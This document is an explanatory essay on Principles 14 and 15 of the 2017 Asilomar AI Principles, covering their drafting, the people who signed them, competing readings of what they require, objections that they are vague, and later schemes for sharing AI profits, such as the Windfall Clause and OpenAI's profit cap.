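# The Shared Benefit and Shared Prosperity Principles of the Asilomar AI Principles

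## What do the two principles say, and how were they written?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, held at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, in January 2017. FLI then put them online as an open letter for anyone to sign. Signing creates no legal duty, and there is no penalty for ignoring the principles. Two of them deal with who gains from AI. Principle 14, the Shared Benefit Principle, is about how many people the technology helps, and Principle 15, the Shared Prosperity Principle, is about the wealth it produces.

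FLI was founded in 2014 and works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI's founders include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the Asilomar process. FLI's first AI conference, held in Puerto Rico in 2015, led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). The Asilomar conference was the follow-up, held at a site already known in the history of science policy because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, unrelated set of principles also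 named after the site.

The invitation-only conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme, which has sessions on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence and law. It also lists a little over 150 attendees, including the organisers, among them academics, lawyers, philosophers and the heads of several AI laboratories. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which does not fit that list.

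### The wording

Principle 14 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reads in full, "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible."

"Benefit" covers any way in which AI leaves a person better off, even if that person never uses it. For example, a patient benefits when software finds a tumour on a scan. "Empower" is narrower. It means enabling people to do things they could not do before, which usually requires access to the technology and some skill in using it. The principle refers to "AI technologies" in the plural, so a specialised tool with a few thousand users need not count against it, provided AI technologies together reach many people. "As many people as possible" concerns the number of people who gain, regardless of how much each gains. The meaning of "possible" is unclear. The limit might be what engineering allows, or the point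 at which a company decides that reaching more people costs too much.

Principle 15 reads, "The economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly ..." It concerns income and wealth, and the words "created by AI" limit it to what AI adds to the economy, which would first have to be separated from growth with other causes. "Broadly" sets a loose standard for the sharing, since it is a matter of degree and does not mean equally. The standard for who should end up better off is strict, because "all of humanity" includes everyone, even people in countries with no AI industry and people who never use the technology.

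A company or government can do well by one principle and badly by the other. If a company gives away an AI tutor that a billion people use but keeps every dollar it earns from advertising, it does well by Principle 14 and badly by Principle 15. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an equal dividend, but only a few large firms can use the best systems, prosperity spreads while few people gain any new ability.

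Neither principle specifies who must act, how, or by when. Some other principles do identify the people involved. Principle 5 addresses "teams developing AI systems", and Principle 9 assigns responsibility to "designers and builders of advanced AI systems". In contrast, the subject of Principle 14 is the technologies, and Principle 15 doesn't specify who should share the prosperity. Both also use "should". The drafters used "must" only in three other principles, on personal data and liberty, on catastrophic risks, and on systems that improve or copy themselves.

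Principle 2 covers some of the same ground as Principle 15. It calls for funding for research on the beneficial use of AI and lists four possible research questions, including: "How can we grow our prosperity through automation while maintaining people's resources and purpose?" People who signed the list therefore endorsed broad sharing as a goal in Principle 15 and acknowledged in Principle 2 that nobody yet knew how to achieve it. The research question is also broader than Principle 15 in one respect, because "purpose" concerns what people would do with their lives if machines did their jobs, which a share of the proceeds would not settle.

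Principle 23, called Common Good, applies only to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Under this principle, developers should build superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals, and for the good of "all humanity rather than one state or organization". This is a condition on building it, while Principle 15 concerns what happens to the wealth afterwards. The drafters also wanted to rule out a single country or company taking the gains. Principles 14 and 15 don't contrast humanity with one state or organization, but they cover all AI, including the ordinary software of 2017.

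### From long list to final vote

The Future of Life Institute described the drafting in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Staff first read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how society should manage it. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list and produced several new principles, improved versions of old ones and, in some cases, competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

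The first of those steps matters most for Principle 14. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, and mentioned those from Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House. He did not mention the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, the text that Principle 14 most resembles. The *Tenets* are eight commitments adopted by the Partnership, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016 to work out good practice in the field. The first begins "We will seek to ensure that AI technologies benefit and empower as many people ...". Principle 14 consists of the last ten words of that quotation with "should" added.

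The Partnership's tenet predates Asilomar by more than three months. The blog New Savanna (2016) preserves a New York Times report of 28 September 2016 that quotes it. FLI knew about the Partnership from the start, since Conn (2016) covered the launch on FLI's site the next day in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chaired the Partnership and sat on the scientific organising committee for Asilomar. Francesca Rossi of IBM was a leader of the Partnership, an adviser to FLI and a member of the same committee. The Partnership's eighth tenet, which refers to "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness", also resembles Asilomar's Principle 4, which refers to a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency". Ten identical words are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the borrowing remains an inference because FLI's account of the drafting does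 not name the reports its staff read.

The tenet is a soft promise ("seek to ensure") by identifiable companies. Removing "We" made the principle a standard for the whole field that no one in particular promised to meet. Asilomar's influence is also harder to trace because the tenet came first, and a later document with the same phrase could have taken it from either text.

Principle 15 has no counterpart among the eight tenets. The closest text is the title of the conference's economics session, which was about how to "grow our prosperity through automation without leaving people lacking income or purpose". The research question in Principle 2 is nearly the same, with "resources" in place of "income". Whether the organisers took the question from a draft of the principles or wrote the draft to match the session, the concern about income was on the agenda before anyone arrived.

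Scott Alexander, a blogger whom FLI had invited, described a lunch session in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. Attendees at each table argued over the wording and decided which principles they supported. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table, explained the moral idea behind each proposal and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obvious answer. Friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to strong emotional investment, and by one account some groups "did everything short of come to blows". Alexander thought most of the drafts were platitudes, citing the idea that AI's benefits should go to everybody. Gizmodo also reported that discussions were often contentious before agreement emerged.

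The groups had little time to discuss each principle. Conn's programme lists two-hour breakout periods on the Friday and the Saturday. Even if the groups spent all four hours on the principles, they had about ten minutes for each of the 23, not counting any discussion over lunch.

The 90% threshold probably favoured general wording, since every specific commitment gives somebody a reason to vote no. On a list of some 150 people, about fifteen objections could block a proposal. However, the figure measures agreement only among FLI's guests, and people can support a sentence without being willing to make the sacrifices it implies. Aguirre told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted a diverse set of stakeholders but also wanted "to ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers". That expertise is a sensible basis for principles about safety and robustness, but a weaker one for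 Principle 15, because knowing how to build an AI system gives a person no special knowledge of how to distribute the income from it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears to have published no earlier drafts and no results for individual principles. Its index of material on the principles, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, lists fourteen articles and fifteen interviews but no drafts or individual results. So it is impossible to tell whether Principle 15 passed with 90% support or unanimously, whether a rival version named who must act or set a firmer duty, or whether either principle was among those participants argued over at the tables.

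### What the economists thought

The economics session took up three hours of the Friday afternoon. Daniela Rus of MIT spoke, then joined Andrew Ng of Baidu, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and others on a panel about how AI was automating and augmenting work. On a second panel, Andrew McAfee of MIT, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn discussed the consequences for the economy and society. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman closed the afternoon with a conversation about what makes people happy.

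Alexander wrote in his Slate Star Codex notes that most of the economists there seemed convinced that technological unemployment, or job losses caused by machines doing the work, was real, important and already happening. Some cited a then-recent paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, *Robots and Jobs*. *Robots and Jobs* compared American local labour markets with more and less exposure to industrial robots. According to the summary Alexander quoted, each additional robot cut employment by about seven workers, and one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6 percent.

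One economist noted that the stirrup made horses more useful, and their number grew. It grew again with the railway, even though trains took over long-distance travel, but fell after the car arrived. Inventions can complement workers or replace them, and a pessimist could argue that AI will do to people what the car did to horses.

Alexander suspected that economists who go to AI conferences are a biased sample, so he checked a standing survey of prominent economists. They were uncertain but leaned towards the same view. His report is still one person's impression, and he kept it general because the conference discouraged guests from recording who said what.

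According to Alexander, many people at the meeting were optimistic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to write software. This remedy fits Principle 15 poorly, because retraining gives people a new ability but leaves them to earn their own share. That is closer to "empower" in Principle 14 than to sharing prosperity. Alexander doubted that retraining would work for everyone, given how many American pupils fail algebra. If Alexander's notes are representative, participants were very concerned about lost income, but their ideas about sharing wealth directly were much less developed.

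### When the principles came out

The principles were public by the end of January 2017, although FLI's page for them is dated 11 August 2017. The August date, which probably marks a re-posting, is repeated in some later copies, including the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*. FLI's account of the drafting is dated 18 January 2017. On 31 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that more than 1,500 people had already signed the principles. A day later, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) called them "recently published" in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* and explained why he refused to sign.

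The January account also needs to be read with care, because FLI has rewritten it. The newsletter of 2 February 2017 quotes sentences from it that are no longer there, and the current version says the principles have "since become" among the most influential of their kind, which nobody could have written ten days after the conference closed. Even so, the description of the drafting may well date from January 2017.

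## Who signed, and what did they think they were agreeing to?

The Asilomar AI Principles have 5,720 signatures, 1,797 from researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 from other people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives the total at the top of its page for the principles, but an older count of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others remains further down. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted at least 1,500 signatories by the end of January 2017, over a quarter of the total. Some of FLI's later open letters drew far more signatures, including 31,810 for its 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

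For its open letters in general, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) confirms signatories' email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. In some cases it also contacts the signatory or finds a public statement confirming that they signed. It is unclear whether FLI ran all these checks in 2017.

The signatures that matter most for Principles 14 and 15 come from people who could expect to control powerful AI systems or the income from them. These signatories include Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI; Ilya Sutskever, its research director at the time; and Dario Amodei, who then worked there and now runs Anthropic. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), a blog post from the month after the conference, lists other early signatories, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook,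 Jeff Dean and Peter Norvig of Google, and Tom Gruber of Apple. The physicist Stephen Hawking, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed.

Blue and Hogan think the principles deserve scrutiny partly because so many signatories are wealthy and powerful. This reason applies especially to Principle 15, since enforcing it would require a few of these people to give something up.

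### What a signature committed people to

Each signature covers all 23 principles. Someone who cared only about autonomous weapons still had to endorse Principles 14 and 15, and someone who objected to one principle had to either accept it or not sign. The conference survey is better evidence of support for the two principles because FLI asked guests about each one separately. But it covered only about 150 people, and there seems to be no comparable survey of the other signatories.

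Some signatories voiced reservations. The computer scientist Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that Principle 19, on the limits of future AI, "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Patrick Lin told Conn that he worried about the moral theory behind Principle 14, though he still signed.

Signing was also not binding, as Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgment, said in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017). He saw the purpose as building a culture and a set of expectations before anyone had a strong incentive to ignore them. People signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature placed no obligation on DeepMind or its owner, Google. The principles also include no procedure for checking what signatories did afterwards.

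Ariel Conn interviewed several researchers for FLI and asked why they had signed. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, wanted to send a collective message because he thought the media and decision-makers misunderstood the field. He said he signed "even if I didn't agree with all the wordings" (Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, 2017). Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, saw the list as something for researchers to rally around, and thought several principles still needed deep research (Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview*, 2017). Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted to show the world that leaders in the field took the issues seriously, even though they were far from solving most of them (Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, 2017).

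Bart Selman of Cornell came closest to describing rules of conduct. He argued that AI researchers and companies needed guidelines now that AI was no longer a purely academic subject (Conn's *Bart Selman Interview*, 2017). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, signed because he thought scientists were responsible for the results of their research and found many of the principles hard to disagree with, though he would have preferred a shorter list (Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview*, 2017).

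When the five explained why they signed, none described anything that they or their employers would now do differently. They treated the list as a public message and a research agenda, so it would be a mistake to read their signatures as promises to share AI's benefits or profits.

### Three readings of Principle 14

Conn also asked people what they thought of individual principles. Greene, Susan Craw and John Havens gave quite different answers about Principle 14. Unlike in the other interviews, Conn did not ask about reasons for signing, and it is unclear whether these three signed. Their answers are better evidence of how informed readers understood the principle than of what signatories meant by it.

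Greene read Principle 14 as a statement about ownership. Some person, company or country will get advanced AI first, and he summarised the principle's message to them as "It's not yours." He compared AI to clean water and the atmosphere, which many people think belong to everyone, regardless of who gets to them first.

Greene borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a fair arrangement is one people would choose without knowing who they would be in it. His argument depends on timing, because in 2017 nobody knew which company or country would develop the most powerful AI. People could therefore agree that it should serve everyone before any of them had a selfish reason to object.

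There are two difficulties with this. Principle 14 is about how many people benefit and doesn't mention ownership, so a company could keep full control of a system, sell it to billions of customers and still satisfy the wording. Greene called the principle "basically another version of the common good principle", and he seems to have carried over the idea from Principle 23 that no single organization should take the gains. The veil was also thinner for some signatories than for others, because the head of a leading laboratory had a much better chance of ending up with this power than a philosophy professor. Greene acknowledged that people might already bet on some firms and countries, and that whoever got the power might change their mind. Early agreement is easy to get because people give up very little at the time, and it may not last for the same reason.

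Craw, who researches AI at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, agreed with Principle 14 but insisted on "AI technologies plural, when it's taken as a whole". The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview* quotes the principle with "AI technology" in the singular, but the published version uses the plural. She explained that some tools make people more efficient at work, while others help them find information or keep in touch.

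This reading is closer to the wording than Greene's, but it makes the principle harder to use against anyone. If only the whole range of AI technologies has to benefit many people, a company whose product serves a rich minority can point to other products that do. Greene's reading would apply to that company directly.

Havens, who ran IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, thought Principle 14 needed an extra clause, "issues of wealth, GDP, notwithstanding", so that AI would benefit people whatever they could afford. He also wanted a few sentences on the differences between developed and developing countries. In Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), he argued that the pursuit of GDP growth drives most manufacturing and favours companies that can afford the technology. Without some change, he thought, AI would not reach as many people as possible, and the principle was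 "purely aspirational".

Havens also suggested how to measure benefit. Developers could choose about ten indicators from existing sets, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers well-being as well as income, and try to improve them. They could then use the results to explain what they had meant by benefit.

*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), which reports responses to Principle 14, includes Havens's proposed clause but not his remark that the principle was purely aspirational. It also quotes Yampolskiy, a signatory, who feared that early access to superior decision-making tools would make the rich richer and help dictators stay in power. He added that AI might extend lives considerably, and that death is one of the ways power changes hands. On this view, who gets access first matters a great deal, even if everyone gets access eventually.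 The phrase "as many people as possible" sets no timetable, so it leaves open who gets access first.

### Principle 15: opportunities or outcomes?

The evidence on Principle 15 is better in one respect, because the Future of Life Institute identifies Banavar, Bengio, Walsh, Yampolskiy and Francesca Rossi of IBM as signatories. In *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*, Conn (2017) reported that the experts all agreed AI must not benefit only a few people. But some of them thought people should have a fair chance to gain from AI, while others thought people should end up with a share of the wealth.

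Suppose AI software replaces 100,000 office clerks and a government offers all of them free retraining, but only 60,000 find new jobs at their old wage. If Principle 15 is about opportunities, the government has done what it should, because everyone had the chance to retrain. If it is about outcomes, the government still owes something to the other 40,000, perhaps paid for by a tax on the firms that saved money.

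Banavar told Conn that he agreed with Principle 15 but would rewrite it so that prosperity was "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". Yet in the same answer he said that everyone should benefit and find their lives changed for the better, which an opportunity cannot guarantee. Rossi, his colleague at IBM, connected the principle to the company's work on education and "re-skilling", which would help people take advantage of AI. Training was the only means of sharing that she mentioned in Conn's article, though she didn't say it was enough. It also suits a technology company, which can train people without giving up any of its profits.

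Bengio told Conn that "dignity and justice mean wealth is redistributed", and that he feared AI would worsen the concentration of wealth and power of the previous 30 years. He also argued that a more equal world would be safer, because he considered irresponsible or malicious use one of the greatest dangers of AI and thought it was more likely in societies with a lot of violence and inequality. This gives people who don't care about equality for its own sake a reason to support Principle 15. However, Bengio offered no evidence for the link, and some of the people best placed to misuse AI are already rich and powerful. His argument would cover them only if equality limited their power as well as helping the poor.

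The article on income inequality includes Banavar's proposed rewording, Bengio's safety argument and Bengio's concern about concentrated wealth. It leaves out Bengio's sentence about redistribution, so readers of the article alone would probably underestimate how much the two men disagreed.

How much the division matters depends partly on what happens to jobs. Yampolskiy expected all of them to disappear, physical and mental, and told Conn that shared prosperity was therefore "the only chance we have to be provided for". If he is right, there would be nothing to retrain for, and people could live only on a share of the proceeds. If AI mostly changes jobs instead of eliminating them, Banavar's and Rossi's approach could help many of those affected, and redistribution would be for those it missed. Two people with the same view of fairness can therefore disagree about policy because they expect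 different things from the technology. Bengio's case for redistribution, however, would hold even if most people kept their jobs.

Weld was more specific about what people might need. While discussing Principle 19, he told the Future of Life Institute that he worried much more about job losses, and about the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), than about AI turning on humanity. Principle 15 is compatible with all of these policies, but signing it did not commit anyone to any of them.

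Walsh questioned whether this was a matter for AI principles. He called Principle 15 "very laudable" and blamed inequality for fracturing societies, citing Brexit and Donald Trump. But he told Conn that the same could be said of most technologies, and Banavar made a similar point. Walsh did expect AI to worsen existing inequality, particularly if it took people's jobs and left the wealth with the owners of the robots. If he is right that the problem is general, ordinary taxes and public services might be better remedies than a special scheme for AI profits. Governments would also not have to work out which part of a country's income AI had created.

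Selman agreed that the benefits should be shared but left the method to politics. He thought technologists should explain how technology contributes to inequality, and then, as he told Conn, "society has to decide how to proceed". This division of labour is reasonable, since AI researchers have no special authority over taxation. It also let him sign Principle 15 without choosing between Banavar's version and Bengio's.

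The wording is closer to Bengio's reading. Under Principle 15, people should share the prosperity, which is more than having a chance to earn some of it, and the stated aim is to benefit all of humanity. Banavar signed the original, but he evidently saw the difference, because he had to rewrite the sentence to make it about opportunity.

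## Are the principles too vague to guide anyone?

Principle 15 must rule something out, because otherwise Banavar would have had no reason to reword it. It is less clear whether the two principles are definite enough to help a company or government choose between real plans. Scott Alexander, Bill Hibbard, Bettina Berendt and Patrick Lin each gave a different reason to doubt that they are.

### Four objections

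When Alexander complained about "generic platitudes", he meant that the principles were too easy to accept. In his Slate Star Codex notes, he compared the lunchtime debates to sensory deprivation, in which people with too little to perceive start to hallucinate. If he was right, participants were arguing about meanings they had read into the principles themselves.

One way to test whether the principles are too vague is to ask whether anyone would defend their opposites. Hardly anyone thinks AI should help as few people as possible, so Principle 14 is close to a platitude. Principle 15 has more content, because someone who thinks a company owes the public nothing from its profits beyond its ordinary taxes has reason to reject it, at least if those taxes do not spread the gains widely.

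Anthony Aguirre defended the near self-evident wording on the grounds that it won broad agreement, and said that action has to follow. Agreement was itself an achievement, since participants were setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity", as Lin told Gizmodo in remarks reposted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* suggests that some people signed the principles on those terms. Weld was "a little bit torn" because he disliked the wording of many principles, but he thought the spirit was right and that it was important to move forward. Aguirre's defence justifies starting with general statements, but only if somebody later uses the agreement to get something more specific.

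Hibbard refused to sign the principles, mainly because they did not require developers to disclose the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He also pointed out that Principles 14 and 15 would permit a world in which displaced workers live on subsistence payments while the owners of large AI systems become enormously rich. He argued that once technology can enhance human brains, differences in wealth would lead to differences in intelligence, and humanity might split into several species.

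The wording rules out part of what Hibbard feared. Suppose a clerk earning $40,000 loses her job to AI and receives $15,000 a year instead. AI has made her worse off, so it has not benefited "all of humanity". If she receives $41,000, she is slightly better off, and the AI's owners could still become trillionaires. "Shared broadly" might exclude such a gap, but nobody can say how large the gap would have to be. Bart Selman answered that society has to decide how to share the gains. That answer is fair but incomplete, and it strengthens Hibbard's main complaint, because voters might not know the purpose of the systems they were deciding about.

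The computer scientist Berendt (2018) argued in *AI for the Common Good* that "as many people as possible" is underspecified unless the reader knows what is possible, and that broadly shared prosperity is underspecified too. She added that the wording allows different distributions of the benefits and leaves open how to settle conflicts between values. For example, a medical AI trained on millions of patients' records without their permission might help more people than one trained only on records shared with consent. Principle 14 favours the first system and Principle 12, on people's control over their own data, favours the second, but the list doesn't rank the two principles.

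Berendt's paper also provides a basis for a reply. Political philosophers distinguish substantive accounts of the common good, which specify what is good for people, from procedural ones, which specify how people should work that out together. Berendt considers purely substantive accounts problematic, partly because authoritarian regimes in the 20th century all claimed to serve some common good. On a procedural view, the roughly 150 conference guests were right not to decide how the world's income should be distributed. But they would then have needed to propose a way to decide it, which neither principle does.

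Lin told Conn that Principle 14 implicitly adopts consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. He worried that this view might permit torturing or severely harming a small group if doing so made the wider community happier overall. He thought engineers found it natural because they are used to working with numbers, while rights and duties are hard to weigh against each other.

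Principle 14 concerns how many people gain rather than total happiness, but a plan that helps millions by harming a few could still rate well under it. However, signatories also endorsed Principle 11, which says AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights and freedoms, so they did not accept Principle 14 as their only standard. Considering consequences also makes it easier to condemn large-scale job losses. Klinova and Korinek (2021) observed in *AI and Shared Prosperity* that, under traditional rule-based ethics, a company may do nothing wrong if its AI obeys every rule but eliminates millions of jobs. Lin's objection is therefore a good reason to read Principle 14 alongside the other principles rather than drop it.

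### A worked example

To see how much guidance the two principles give, suppose 100 people each have an income of 10, and AI adds 100 to their combined income of 1,000. The table compares three ways the gain could be distributed.

| Outcome | Who gets what | People better off | Income growth of the poorest 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 people gain 0.1 each and one gains 90.1 | 100 | 1% |
| B | Everyone gains 1 | 100 | 10% |
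| C | 90 people gain about 1.22 each and 10 lose 1 each | 90 | About 6.7% |

The third column follows Principle 14 and counts the people who benefit. A and B tie, even though one person in A takes 90% of the gain, and C comes last.

The fourth column shows one way to make Principle 15 measurable. It tracks shared prosperity as the World Bank measured it until recently, by the annual growth in household income or consumption per person among the poorest 40 percent of a country's population (Haddad, Nguyen and Wu). *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a version of this definition in arguing that generative AI concentrates wealth. In C, the poorest 40 people are the ten losers, with 9 each, and 30 of the winners, with about 11.22 each. Their combined income rises from 400 to about 427. On this measure, B ranks first, then C, then A.

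The World Bank has since replaced it, partly because it mostly reflects people near the top of the poorest 40 percent and can hide what happens to the very poorest. The World Bank's *Global Prosperity Gap* describes the new measure as the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a set standard. The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* gives the current standard as $28 a day, so someone on $14 counts as 2 and someone on $7 as 4. The world average was 4.5 in 2026. If the incomes in the example are dollars per day, the gap starts at 2.80 and falls to about 2.55 in B, 2.56 in C and 2.75 in A. The ranking is the same, but B and C are now almost level.

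B is first or joint first on every measure, so the principles favor it when it is available. They conflict when the choice is between A and C. C spreads the money much more widely but leaves ten people poorer than they were before AI, and the wording doesn't settle which matters more.

People could also turn A or C into B by moving money. From C, each of the 90 winners would give up about 0.22 to pay the ten losers 2 each. From A, one person would have to give up 89.1. The second transfer is probably much harder to arrange, because the person paying has far more to lose and more money to resist with.

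### Applying the test to 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, which is encouraging for Principle 14 but doesn't show that anyone has kept it. Some users may gain little or be harmed, and other people benefit without using AI, such as patients whose doctors use it. The larger problem is deciding what counts as "possible". A billion is roughly one person in eight, and whether that is as many as possible depends on what it would have taken to reach the others, which the principle doesn't address.

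The share of income that goes to workers is relevant to Principle 15. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, and that share has drifted down since the early 1970s. Most of the rest is profits, rent, interest, the income of the self-employed and an allowance for worn-out equipment.

We would expect the workers' share of income to fall if AI were moving income from workers to owners, but the decline began decades before modern AI, so it does not show that AI is the cause. Principle 15 covers only prosperity "created by AI", while the figure covers the whole economy of one country. Workers' pay can also rise while their share falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 110 and the workers' share drops from 50% to 49%, their pay rises from 50 to 53.9. The figure also leaves out what governments redistribute through taxes and benefits. The decline is a reason to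 worry about Principle 15, but proving a breach would require estimating how much of it AI had caused and then saying how small a share is too small.

### Can anyone make them more precise?

The Partnership on AI, whose first tenet closely resembles Principle 14, later took up this problem. Its *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative* asked how a company that took shared prosperity seriously would be tangibly different, and how the company could measure its progress. It compared this to climate policy, since no business could have promised to cut its emissions before anyone knew how to measure them. The Partnership's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021) then proposed that AI companies adopt targets for creating good jobs and not destroying them.

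Klinova and Korinek offered a test for individual products. A developer asks which workers an AI system will displace and which it will create work for, then whether lower prices will increase sales and hiring, and how suppliers and other firms will respond. A customer service chatbot, for example, displaces call-centre staff and creates a smaller number of jobs, mostly for graduates, although cheaper service may increase demand for the company's other workers. The test usually gives the direction of the effect but not its exact size. Developers can still use it to compare two designs, which they can't do with Principle 15 alone.

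The most precise proposal is for AI firms to sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. It appears in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and in a longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). Both define a windfall as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Smaller payments begin at 0.1%, so that firms get used to paying. The rates are illustrative, and each applies only to the profits within its bracket, as with income tax.

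| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits large enough to owe anything. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, below the 0.1% threshold.

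O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing windfall profits might be better overall than a windfall clause. But a clause needs only the consent of individual firms, and its proceeds can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue, which matters for a principle about "all of humanity". Firms might try to avoid the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, though they expect that other loopholes would remain.

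It is less clear that the firms most likely to earn a windfall would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm gives up little by signing while windfall profits remain unlikely, and that it immediately gains goodwill from employees and the public. By the same reasoning, a firm that expects a windfall has the most to lose by signing, which is why they call the project time-sensitive. Investors might also prefer competitors that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues say the project may not be worth pursuing if a clause would unavoidably create such perverse incentives.

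Both versions cite the Asilomar AI Principles, and the 2020 report quotes Principle 15 in full. The quotation comes in the discussion of whether firms would sign, where the report presents the endorsement of the goal by leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook as a hopeful sign. FLI also helped fund the work, and the acknowledgements thank Aguirre for comments or other contributions. The quotation is the best evidence for Aguirre's defence of general wording, because people used the agreement to argue for something specific. It doesn't show that Principle 15 produced the clause. The clause also covers only extreme profits, so in the 2060 example a firm could earn $268 billion a year and owe nothing. The report doesn't settle who would receive the money and only sketches how a fund might distribute it.

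In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promises appear under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", which is similar to Principle 15, though the Charter doesn't cite Asilomar. Unlike Principle 15, the Charter is clear about who must act, because OpenAI was making promises about its own conduct.

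A year later OpenAI set a numerical limit on what investors could earn when it created a company that could take outside investment. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion, and if the stake returned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Like the Windfall Clause, the limit mattered only if the company became extraordinarily profitable.

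OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, as Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* explains. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion. It will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion, which implies the Foundation owns about 26%. The Foundation has also earmarked $25 billion for medical research and for making society more resilient to AI.

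Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argued that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a real advantage, because under the cap the nonprofit would have received money only after investors had received their maximum, and perhaps never. But it gave up most of the gain it would have had if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which is the case Principle 15 is most concerned with. Its share of profits would then have grown under the cap, but now it stays at about a quarter, plus whatever the milestone adds. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, regarded the change as expropriation, but allowed for reasonable disagreement about how much the nonprofit lost.

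OpenAI could make this change without giving up its stated aim, since "for the benefit of all" is compatible with a cap, a 26% stake or many other arrangements. It has also reworded that aim. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement across nine tax filings, and OpenAI said the new wording expressed the same goal. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 lists "universal prosperity" among its principles, explaining that the company wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life" (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike the Charter's promise about how OpenAI would use its influence, this is a hope about how the world will turn out.

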